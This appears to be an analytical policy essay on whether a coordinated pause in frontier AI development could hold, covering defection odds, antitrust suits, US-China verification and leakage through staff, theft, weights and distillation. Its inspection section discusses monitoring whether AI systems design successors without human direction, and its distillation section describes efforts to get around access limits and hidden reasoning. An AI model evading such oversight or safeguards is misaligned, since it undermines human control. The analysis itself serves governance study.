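Frontier AI seems to have fewer leading developers than recombinant DNA had capable laboratories, and about as many as H5N1 research had. A short pause among those developers would therefore probably not require an unusually large number of commitments.

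The premise is stronger for followers and governments. A molecular biology laboratory that was a year behind in 1974 had no investors offering to fund its efforts to catch up, whereas many AI followers do. Rivalry between states is also stronger now. The Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme in the 1970s, but neither superpower treated gene splicing as the key to economic and military leadership. In 2012, scientists in Harbin and Hong Kong signed the same H5N1 statement as their American colleagues, but the US and Chinese governments now both treat AI as a contest they must not lose.

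### When everyone has to keep a promise

Suppose each party to a pause keeps it with probability *p*, whatever the others do. All *n* parties then keep it with probability *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 0.95, the results are:

| Parties | Chance that all of them keep the pause |
|---|---|
| 2 | 90% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |

With 20 parties, at least one will probably break the pause even though each is very reliable. For 20 parties to be as likely as five to keep the pause, each would have to be 98.7% reliable.

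On average, only one of the 20 breaks the pause, so most of the work still stops. That is a good result if the pause is meant to reduce the total amount of dangerous work, but a bad one if a single party can do the damage alone, as He Jiankui did when he edited human embryos.

The calculation also assumes that the parties decide independently, which molecular biologists in 1974 did not, because they knew and watched one another. If being watched raised each party's reliability from 95% to 99%, the chance that all 20 would keep the pause would be 82%, higher than for five parties who were each 95% reliable and could not see one another. This may help explain how a moratorium could hold in a field with so many capable laboratories. AI companies watch one another too, but a company can train a model for months before outsiders learn of it.

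Parties who watch one another can also copy a defection. Suppose ten parties each have a 95% chance of keeping a pause on their own, but once anyone breaks it, each of the others follows with probability one half. The chance that all ten keep it is still 60%, but the expected number of defectors rises from 0.5 to about 2.3. Such a pause tends either to hold completely or to fail badly. The risk of being copied may also make the first defection less likely, since a company gains little from breaking a pause if its rivals follow within days.

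### The argument over slowing down in September 2026

AI companies' staff have described this problem. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading developers asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. In their statement, quoted in Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*, the employees acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

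On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, then coordinate their pace within the industry, and that governments finally cooperate worldwide. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind supported him the same day, but they had not agreed on how to carry out the plan. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators but did not commit his company to any particular speed.

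US officials mostly opposed the idea. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China and that AI companies can regulate themselves. President Trump wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China". He also called the fear of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

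Johnson's objection is about losing a lead rather than about leakage. It is a strong objection to a moratorium that binds only Americans, but a much weaker one if the moratorium also binds China. Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, has proposed the second kind, in which both countries would stop training and releasing new models until they could be sure of keeping control of them. Amodei, who shares some of Johnson's concern, wrote that an agreement with China needs "ironclad verifiability" unless it is so limited that cheating would not threaten a country's military survival.

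Smaller developers fear that a slowdown would make today's ranking permanent. Bellamy told NPR that in an industry-wide freeze the company with the strongest model would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few companies that already have the most compute, capital and customers. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, similarly argues that regulation would burden new companies more than rich ones. The smaller developers have a commercial interest in the outcome, as Anthropic does, but they could still be right.

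Their complaint depends on how the slowdown is designed. If everyone had to stop where they stood, Bellamy's institute would remain six months behind. A ceiling at the level of today's best models would let it catch up but not overtake. Governments could instead exempt smaller developers entirely. That could be the fairest design for followers but also the one that leaks most, because investors and engineers leaving the paused companies would have an obvious place to go.

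Chinese commentators see the American debate as an attempt to contain China. Qi's article in the state-run newspaper *Global Times* quotes several of them. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said American companies want everyone else to slow down while they keep going. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. *China Daily*, another state newspaper, compared the proposal to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

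Amodei's essay gave them some grounds for this reading, since it also urged tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against Chinese distillation of American models. Ma's prediction that no company would really slow down was too strong, because OpenAI had already paused some of its training that summer. But the suspicion is still an obstacle, because a government that expects its rival to cheat has less reason to keep its own promise and may see a foreign pause as a chance to move ahead.

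### Whether a race is worth winning

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that governments racing to lead in AI are giving up safety rules for fear of each other, and will not get the benefits they hope for. A lead does not last, since by his figures the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Deregulation may not speed up innovation, because investors and companies often prefer clear rules to uncertainty. It also does not make a country safer if it helps terrorists obtain weapons and leads to AI systems that nobody can control.

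A simple game shows what is in dispute. Suppose a country scores 3 points if both countries hold back, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. The remaining outcome is racing alone. If that is worth 4 points, the country should race whatever its rival does. If it is worth only 2, because an unsafe system would endanger the winner too, the country does best by copying its rival. When it thinks the rival will hold back with probability *q*, it expects:

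holding back: 3*q*

racing: 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q*

It should hold back if *q* is more than one half. Abiri's evidence suggests that winning alone is worth less than governments believe. Johnson and Trump speak as if it were worth 4.

The shrinking gap does not clearly support Abiri. A lead that disappears within months may not be worth sacrificing safety for, but a country that paused alone would also lose it quickly. Qi reports a more recent figure of 2.7% from Stanford University's *AI Index*, so the gap has stayed small. But even a small difference in test scores could matter a great deal if the leader's models speed up its own research. Abiri's point about innovation, like the biotechnology companies' record of following the DNA rules, is better evidence about safety standards than about pauses.

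### Antitrust limits on an agreement

Antitrust law may prevent companies from agreeing to slow down together, even if they all want to. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, warns that a coordinated slowdown could count as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Berg's committee had little reason to worry about this in 1974, because its members were not competing to sell spliced DNA.

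Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. A society of professional engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous work, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the case as a reason to doubt that officials are allowed to weigh safety benefits against lost competition at all.

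Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Their evidence includes the executives' public replies to Amodei and the employees' July statement. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

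The plaintiffs will have to show there was an agreement. An executive who publicly praises a rival's proposal has not necessarily promised to carry it out.

The case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other companies and to invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge has since refused to let it separate (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, published 16 November). That ruling did not settle whether the companies had agreed to anything.

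Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, was more welcoming and offered to meet with any developer that had a concern. Most of the experts who responded to the Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed an exemption, but many wanted officials to publish guidance.

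In 2014 the two agencies issued guidance saying that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains why this precedent may not help with a slowdown. Companies that warn each other about security flaws remain free to compete, whereas an agreement on release dates, training budgets or the pace of research limits competition.

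A company can also ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter*, which states whether the department intends to challenge a planned arrangement. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) notes that the department relaunched these letters on 8 July 2026 and four weeks later withdrew one it had issued in 1987. Even a letter that stays in force describes only the department's own intentions. Customers could still sue, so a letter would not have ruled out the September case.

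Four non-profit organisations sued in California state court on 12 November to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. They argue that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems. If they won, the order would bind all five companies without any agreement between them, and so would avoid the antitrust problem. A statute could do the same, but neither would bind a developer in China.

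### Inspectors inside each other's laboratories

Two governments that agreed to a slowdown would each need to know whether the other was complying. Chip monitoring can reveal large training runs, but it provides little information about what researchers are doing with the chips. AI Frontiers published a proposal for whole-laboratory inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies.

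The inspectors would have physical access to offices and data centres, and read-only access to the company's messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Companies already collect most of this information. AI programs could search it for suspicious activity, and inspectors could question staff about anything the programs flagged.

This would allow more precise rules than a limit on the size of training runs. Inspectors could examine the jobs that used the most compute and check whether AI systems were designing their successors without human direction. They could limit how long an AI agent worked alone. They could also check *post-training*, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model particular skills and behaviour, and allow safety training while forbidding training that made the model much more capable.

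Companies would object that inspectors from a rival country could take their trade secrets. AI Frontiers replies that inspections would change little because foreign governments can already steal those secrets by bribing employees or breaking into computers. This is the weakest part of the proposal, because inspectors would have authorized access to nearly all of a company's secrets, while a spy gets only some of them and at some risk. If the agreement later collapsed, the country that had been behind would resume the race with the leader's methods. If secrets already escape as easily as AI Frontiers claims, a leader's advantage is hard to protect with or without inspections.

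An inspector checking whether an AI company is obeying limits on research has to read the research. The proposal compares its inspectors with the Americans and Russians who counted warheads at each other's bases, but an inspector can count warheads without learning how to build one, and the treaties let each side cover the warheads during a count.

Inspectors also see only the laboratories they know about. To find hidden ones, AI Frontiers proposes tracking chips, much as the draft agreement on chip monitoring does, with satellite images as a further check. These methods are best at finding large projects. A deal between two countries would not cover trailing developers in other countries, so the two governments would have to either persuade those countries to join or cut off their supply of chips.

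If either country refused inspections, AI Frontiers suggests that the other could slow it down with export controls, sabotage of suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. Sabotage and cyberattacks might delay a rival, but they could also start the conflict the agreement was meant to prevent. A country that had been attacked would also be unlikely to admit the attacker's inspectors.

In the game above, inspections raise *q*, each country's confidence that the other is holding back. That could be enough to get both to hold back if racing alone is worth 2 points. If it is worth 4, inspections help only when a country that cheats can expect a quick and severe response.

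### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments are talking, though about much less than this. After Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese government calls it AI.

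Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans on 10 November and expected the United States and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The incident channel could help during a slowdown, because a government that can ask about a suspicious event is less likely to assume the worst and abandon the agreement.

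Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He also said this had "nothing to do with competition", and he still wanted American developers to keep their lead.

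Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. China's Commerce Ministry threatened to retaliate. The restrictions may slow Chinese developers, and they would close one route by which work could leak during an American slowdown. But they also strengthen China's suspicion that the US wants to contain it, which makes a joint slowdown harder to negotiate.

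None of the commitments announced so far limits how fast either country develops AI. They come closer to the second kind of agreement Amodei described, in which cheating would do limited military harm, although a secretly automated weapon could still be dangerous. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff cuts and an expiring trade truce still to settle.

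## How staff, know-how, code and model weights move

As long as no agreement binds both the United States and China, developers in one country could take over work that developers in the other had stopped. They would need some of the people, methods, files or models behind it. The sceptic's fifth premise is that these were hard to move in biology and are easy to move in AI. AI files do travel more easily than viruses, but nobody can take a frontier training run abroad as luggage, the way four Harvard scientists could take an insulin project to England in 1978.

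The table compares the two fields. The times are rough judgements and cover only the transfer, not the time a recipient then needs to get results.

| Channel | Field | Time to transfer | Needed at the destination | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | biology | weeks | a suitable laboratory, sometimes with high containment | visas, careers, few such laboratories |
| | AI | weeks to months | many skilled colleagues and thousands of chips | contracts, unearned shares, visas |
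| Tacit knowledge | biology | weeks to months of practice | similar materials and equipment | habits that differ between laboratories |
| | AI | months to years of practice | large training runs to learn on | few teams have such runs |
| Published methods | biology | none, once published | skill and materials | caution about dangerous details |
| | AI | none, once published | chips to apply them | commercial secrecy |
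| Material | biology: strains and plasmids | days | trained staff, sometimes containment | permits and transfer agreements |
| | AI: weights and code | minutes to hours | chips for weights, engineers for code | security |
| Outputs | biology: data and products | days to months | equipment to analyse them | publication delays, patents |
| | AI: a model's answers | seconds | chips and a model to train | account bans, hidden reasoning |

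### What a laboratory protocol leaves out

A published protocol lists the ingredients, temperatures and times for an experiment, but not everything an experienced scientist does. In *The Sociology of a Genetic Engineering Technique* (1992), the sociologists Kathleen Jordan and Michael Lynch studied the *plasmid prep*, a routine procedure for separating plasmids from the bacteria that carry them. Written instructions were easy to find, yet laboratories and individual scientists did the prep differently, and the scientists could not always explain which of their habits mattered.

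A newcomer who followed the instructions exactly might fail without knowing why, and would usually learn faster by working beside someone who already knew the technique. Experts also had trouble in unfamiliar places. Axel Ullrich knew how to clone the insulin gene, but his materials became contaminated on the way to France.

The need for this kind of knowledge delayed newcomers more than it shut them out. Many students learned the plasmid prep, and suppliers later sold kits that made it easier. In the earlier calculation of when moving is worthwhile, tacit knowledge adds to *s*, the months a new site needs to get ready. Three extra months would use up much of a seven-month moratorium but little of a three-year funding pause. However, Jordan and Lynch studied ordinary laboratory work, not attempts to take over a paused experiment.

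Biological materials were easier to copy than the sceptic suggests. A plasmid copies itself inside bacteria, so a laboratory that receives one tube can grow as much as it wants and send samples to others. The UCSF insulin group already had the plasmid pBR322, so any restraint had to come from the rules, which the group broke by using the plasmid before NIH had certified it. A dangerous virus also multiplies, but handling it safely requires a containment laboratory, which cannot be moved.

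### How often AI researchers change employers

AI researchers change employers often, and AI companies compete hard to hire them. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though a Meta executive said he was exaggerating. A year later two of Google's best-known researchers left within a day of each other. Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Google's work on its Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, went to Anthropic.

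Their moves fit a wider pattern that Nolan (2026) describes in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. She reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track about 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to three competitors: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

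Zeki also compares hiring with departures. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 such people for each one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in mid-2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. A high ratio may only reflect a company's fast growth, so it doesn't measure what share of the staff leaves.

Retention figures are better for that, though the available ones are older. Fortune (2025) reported an analysis by SignalFire, a venture capital firm, which put retention at 80% for Anthropic, 78% for DeepMind and 67% for OpenAI. Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025) gives 64% for Meta and explains that the measure is the share of new employees still at the company after two years. If people leave at a steady rate, Anthropic was losing about 11% of these employees a year and OpenAI about 18%:

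1 − √0.80 ≈ 11%

1 − √0.67 ≈ 18%

In its next report, SignalFire (2026) put attrition among engineers at twelve large technology companies at about 9%. The AI figures cover only recent hires and include non-engineers, but there is little sign that AI companies keep their staff unusually well.

#### What holds them back

Some employers use *non-compete clauses*, which bar departing employees from working for a competitor for a set time. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, does not enforce most of them. English courts will enforce reasonable ones, so a researcher in DeepMind's London office may have to wait longer to join a competitor than a colleague in California would.

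Shares can give employees a stronger reason to stay than contracts do. Employees usually earn their shares over several years and lose any they haven't yet earned if they leave early. But this only works while they expect the shares to be valuable. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that the chance to own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public had drawn people away. A pause that lowered a company's expected value would weaken its employees' incentive to stay and give them less to do.

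National borders matter more when a government imposes the slowdown. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, the most popular destinations for people leaving DeepMind, are all American, so one US rule could slow all three. The staff figures are therefore strong evidence about what could happen if one company stopped alone, but much weaker evidence about a national slowdown.

Moves to China would matter more in that case. Fortune (2026) notes that Chinese start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have built competitive models without competing for the same talent as the leading American companies. These start-ups don't appear to need many American recruits, but they might hire some if a slowdown made them available.

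The Chinese government also tries to keep its own experts at home. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Such advice would reduce leakage from a Chinese slowdown to American companies, but it does not stop a Chinese researcher in California from going home, which is what would matter during an American slowdown.

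Europe is a more likely destination for some staff. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the research and engineering hires that Zeki counted in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. By 2025–26 its share had fallen to 18.6%, Nolan reports, and the French developer Mistral was among the companies that gained the most. An American rule would not bind Mistral, and a DeepMind researcher in London could join it without moving to a rival state, perhaps without relocating at all.

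### What a departing researcher leaves behind

By Zeki's count, the ten companies it tracks have an average of about 2,000 researchers and engineers each. Not all of them work on the largest models, but a frontier developer needs many more people than the insulin groups did. Even AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes and a much more specialised project than a frontier language model, had 29 named authors. Thirteen of the 29 have since left DeepMind. Such departures could seriously weaken the original team without giving any one competitor enough people to rebuild it.

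Much of the skill in frontier AI also comes from practice. In a long training run, chips fail, connections break and the model can suddenly stop improving. Experienced engineers may recognise the early signs and know which problems they can ignore. A researcher with a small cluster can study the theory but can't get much practice with problems that appear only when thousands of chips work together. If the largest runs stopped for years, even the leading companies might lose some of this skill.

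Nolan reports that relatively few people have the experience to train and improve frontier models. If so, a competitor might need only a few recruits to fill the gaps in its existing team. A recruit can also pass on what failed, which companies rarely publish.

Suppose a developer has 20 ideas to test at $5 million each, and only one works. Testing them in random order would cost $52.5 million on average. A recruit who already knows which one works would cut that to $5 million, which may help explain why companies make such large offers. The law forbids recruits to hand over trade secrets, but it is hard to stop them from skipping experiments they know will fail.

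The saving depends on the new employer having chips. Buying 20,000 Nvidia H100s at about $31,000 each costs about $625 million, not counting buildings, power or staff. Most researchers who leave a large company cannot raise that much, although famous ones sometimes can. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on game-playing systems, started a London company that raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left with three colleagues in August 2026 to found another start-up.

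A well-funded new company can still lose researchers. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in 2025. Fortune reported that several of its researchers left in January 2026, some for OpenAI. Talented people often prefer to join an established developer, where the chips and colleagues are already in place. If one company paused, leakage would probably go first to its largest active competitors and more slowly to new companies.

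### The theft of Google's supercomputer designs

Stolen documents can cross borders without the team that wrote them. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files to a personal account for about a year, starting in May 2022. The files held more than 2,000 pages on Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, according to San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. They covered hardware and software for training and running models, and the charges did not include theft of model weights.

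While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company and then founded his own, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document in which Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Doing so would still have required thousands of chips, a data centre and engineers able to adapt Google's designs to different equipment, and these would have made up most of the cost. None of the reports on the trial describes a working supercomputer built from the files.

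In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The judge overturned the espionage convictions in August because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. He upheld the theft convictions but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

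The case took about three years and eight months from the first copied file to the verdict. A prosecution may deter other employees, but it would come far too late to stop anyone from using stolen designs during a six-month pause. One case is also weak evidence of how common such theft is. Investigators are more likely to catch disorganised thieves, so more skilful ones may never reach court.

Google had not paused anything when Ding took the files. His theft is evidence that AI designs can travel, but it was not leakage.

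### Weights, code and training recipes

A copied set of weights is useful as soon as its new owner has somewhere to run it. Suppose a model has one trillion weights and each takes up one byte. The file is one terabyte, and a connection of ten gigabits a second could carry it in about 13 minutes:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits a second = 800 seconds

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold the file. A cluster within the draft agreement's limit of 16 unmonitored chips could therefore run a large model for a small number of users, but would be far too slow to train one.

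A group that obtains a model's weights gets the abilities that the developer spent months producing, without needing to understand how the developer produced them. It may not need to steal the weights, because several developers publish the weights of models not far behind the best.

Building a model's successor takes more than the model's weights. The weights are the result of training, and nobody can read them as instructions for repeating it. They don't contain the training data, the programs that selected and cleaned it, or the records of failed experiments. A larger successor also needs new weights, which its developer must usually train from the beginning.

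Further training can considerably improve a copied model at particular tasks. But someone who wants to keep up with the frontier for several years will eventually need the *training recipe*: the choice and order of the data, the settings of the run, and the methods for the later stages in which the model learns to reason and use tools. The recipe and its code can be reused with more data and more chips, so they are more valuable than weights for continued development, although they can't produce a model without compute.

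The difference is shrinking as models do more of the research. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, points out that a model able to write code by itself can help build its successor. A copied model could then supply some of the skilled work its new owner lacks. It would still need chips to run on and more for the experiments it proposed.

A pause would also make stolen weights useful for longer. When new models appear every few months, a copy soon falls behind. If every frontier developer stopped for a year, a copy made on the first day would still be among the best models when the year ended. A government planning a pause would therefore have good reason to secure existing weights better before the pause began.

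Recipes and data also spread legally. According to ChinaTalk, developers buy datasets and *reinforcement learning environments*, which are practice tasks with a way of scoring the model's attempts. Leading companies pay high prices for the newest ones, and suppliers often sell them more widely and for far less a few months later. A follower can then train on the same tasks without learning anything from the leader's staff.

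Know-how also spreads through publication, though companies have restricted what they publish. In 2025 DeepMind introduced stricter reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, according to the *Financial Times*, which Nolan cites. The embargo delays competitors' access to useful methods, but it may also have encouraged some researchers who wanted to publish to leave, taking unpublished knowledge with them.

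Biologists in 1974 were eager to publish, so an outsider could probably read more about the experiments they had paused than a competitor can read about a frontier training run today.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, which requires only the model's answers, not its files. Companies often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over competitors that do it on a large scale without permission.

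In February 2026, three leading American developers disclosed large campaigns to extract their models' abilities, according to Just Security, an online journal on law and security. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Anthropic published the most detailed figures in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and, seven months later, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). A letter to US senators, covered in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*, gives an intermediate count. An *exchange* is one request to the model and its answer.

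| When Anthropic disclosed it | Companies it accused | Period of activity | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | not given | over 16 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | April to June 2026 | 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million |
| | Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million |
| | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million |

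The two counts for Alibaba overlap in time, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The later count is more than five times as large, possibly because the campaign grew quickly or because Anthropic found activity it had missed in June. Anthropic says the campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak. It averaged about 1.6 million a day over the three months.

Anthropic says it is highly confident about which companies ran the campaigns. However, it competes with those companies and has called for tighter restrictions on them, and no outside body appears to have checked its figures. The totals measure how much material the companies collected, not how much their models improved. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* notes that even the largest campaign may not have succeeded, because some recent models give less helpful answers when they detect distillation.

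Anthropic replies that, in its own tests, distillation produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. If so, the later exchanges in a campaign of 151 million may have added much less than the earlier ones.

#### How well the countermeasures work

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic reported early evidence of a fall of about 90 to 99% in the material that distillers could collect (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). The figure mainly concerns Claude's *reasoning*, the working that the model writes out before it answers, which is especially useful for training another model. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, and says its detection system wrongly flags less than 0.1% of legitimate use.

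OpenAI has also reported progress. According to ChinaTalk, it had testers try to recover its models' hidden reasoning, and their success rate fell from 54% to under 1%. Anthropic's figure instead measures how much text distillers obtained.

The range in Anthropic's estimate is wider than it looks, since a 99% reduction leaves one-tenth as much material as a 90% reduction. Applied to a campaign the size of Alibaba's, the two rates would leave:

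151 million × 10% ≈ 15 million exchanges

151 million × 1% ≈ 1.5 million exchanges

The higher figure is close to the total that Anthropic found alarming in February. The comparison is loose because a distiller that loses access to the reasoning may still receive the final answers.

A model's answers can be valuable even when its reasoning is hidden, especially in programming. ChinaTalk explains that a customer can still see the code the model writes and the actions it takes on the customer's computer. A competitor can test whether the code works and train on the successful examples. Hiding the reasoning protects more in mathematics problems, where the visible answer may be a single number.

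Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new safeguards. ANI's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company has already turned away significant revenue and trillions of *tokens*, the short pieces of text that models process. Anthropic could cut off many more distillers by selling only to customers whose identity it had thoroughly checked, but it would also lose legitimate customers and their revenue.

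To distill another company's model, a company still needs chips, a model of its own good enough to learn from the answers, and engineers who can combine those answers with other training. Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek already had all three. A small company that collected the same 151 million exchanges would probably get much less from them.

### What a pause would add

All the distillation campaigns in the table began without a pause. If they went on at the same rate while Anthropic had stopped training, they would count as continuation. The same applies to job changes, published papers and theft that would have happened anyway.

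The leakage a pause adds is easiest to estimate for staff. Suppose a company with 1,000 researchers stops its training runs for six months. At Anthropic's 2025 retention rate, about 54 of them would have left in that time anyway. If 120 leave, the pause caused 66 of the departures. If 60% of those 66 join other frontier developers, the share that went from DeepMind to three competitors, the pause moves about 40 researchers, or 4% of the original staff, to similar work elsewhere. Counting all 120 departures would give 12%.

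The invented 4% is a share of people, and the share of work that leaks could be lower or higher. It could be lower because forty recruits at a company with a fixed number of chips would partly compete with existing staff for computing time, and might take jobs that would otherwise have gone to someone else. But the people who leave first may be the most ambitious, and a few of them could take the paused company's best ideas with them.

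The employees' statement of July 2026 suggests that some researchers would welcome a slowdown. These researchers may be more willing to stay at a company that slows down, but the specialists whom competitors most want may not be among them.

A pause could also make more data, practice tasks and chips available to followers. The paused company's suppliers of data and practice tasks would lose a customer, and might offer their newest products to followers sooner or at a lower price. Chips the company left idle could also go to followers. All of this could happen without a researcher changing jobs or a spy stealing a file, so a government that watched only the paused company's staff and weights could miss it.

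If a company pauses training but keeps selling its existing models, competitors have more time to copy them by distillation, which means training their own models on the answers. They cannot copy a model the company never trained, though, and they would gain less and less from collecting more answers from the old ones. If the company also stopped selling its models, only competitors who had already collected answers could still distill them, but customers would lose access and the company would lose a lot of revenue.

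How many researchers leave during a slowdown will depend partly on what work they can still do. An AI company that had to stop only its largest training runs could move people to smaller models, safety research or existing products, much as a biologist in 1974 could switch to a permitted experiment. A limit on research itself would leave researchers with fewer alternatives and make jobs at active competitors more attractive.

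## Whether rivals speed up or slow down when the leader slows

Followers might hire a paused company's staff and rent its idle chips, but they would also have less of its new work to learn from. The sceptic assumes that this loss would not slow them much, which is reasonable if they advance mainly through their own research, but less so if they rely on learning from the leader.

Some diffusion happens when rivals learn from the leader what is possible, and a leader that has stopped no longer provides that information. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one developer makes a breakthrough, others know they can do it too and try harder. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several developers followed within months, some with several times less training compute.

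The effect is gradual. When the leader stops, a follower six months behind still has six months of the leader's work to absorb. Less of that work remains as the follower catches up, and once it has caught up, it must find everything for itself.

### How far behind the followers are

Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. For each day, Epoch took the best Chinese model's score on an index that combines many tests and counted the time since the best American model scored no higher. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download them, so the gap between open and closed models is about the same. Epoch's estimate of four months for downloadable models, quoted in coverage of Anthropic's share offering, is at the bottom of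 the range for Chinese models.

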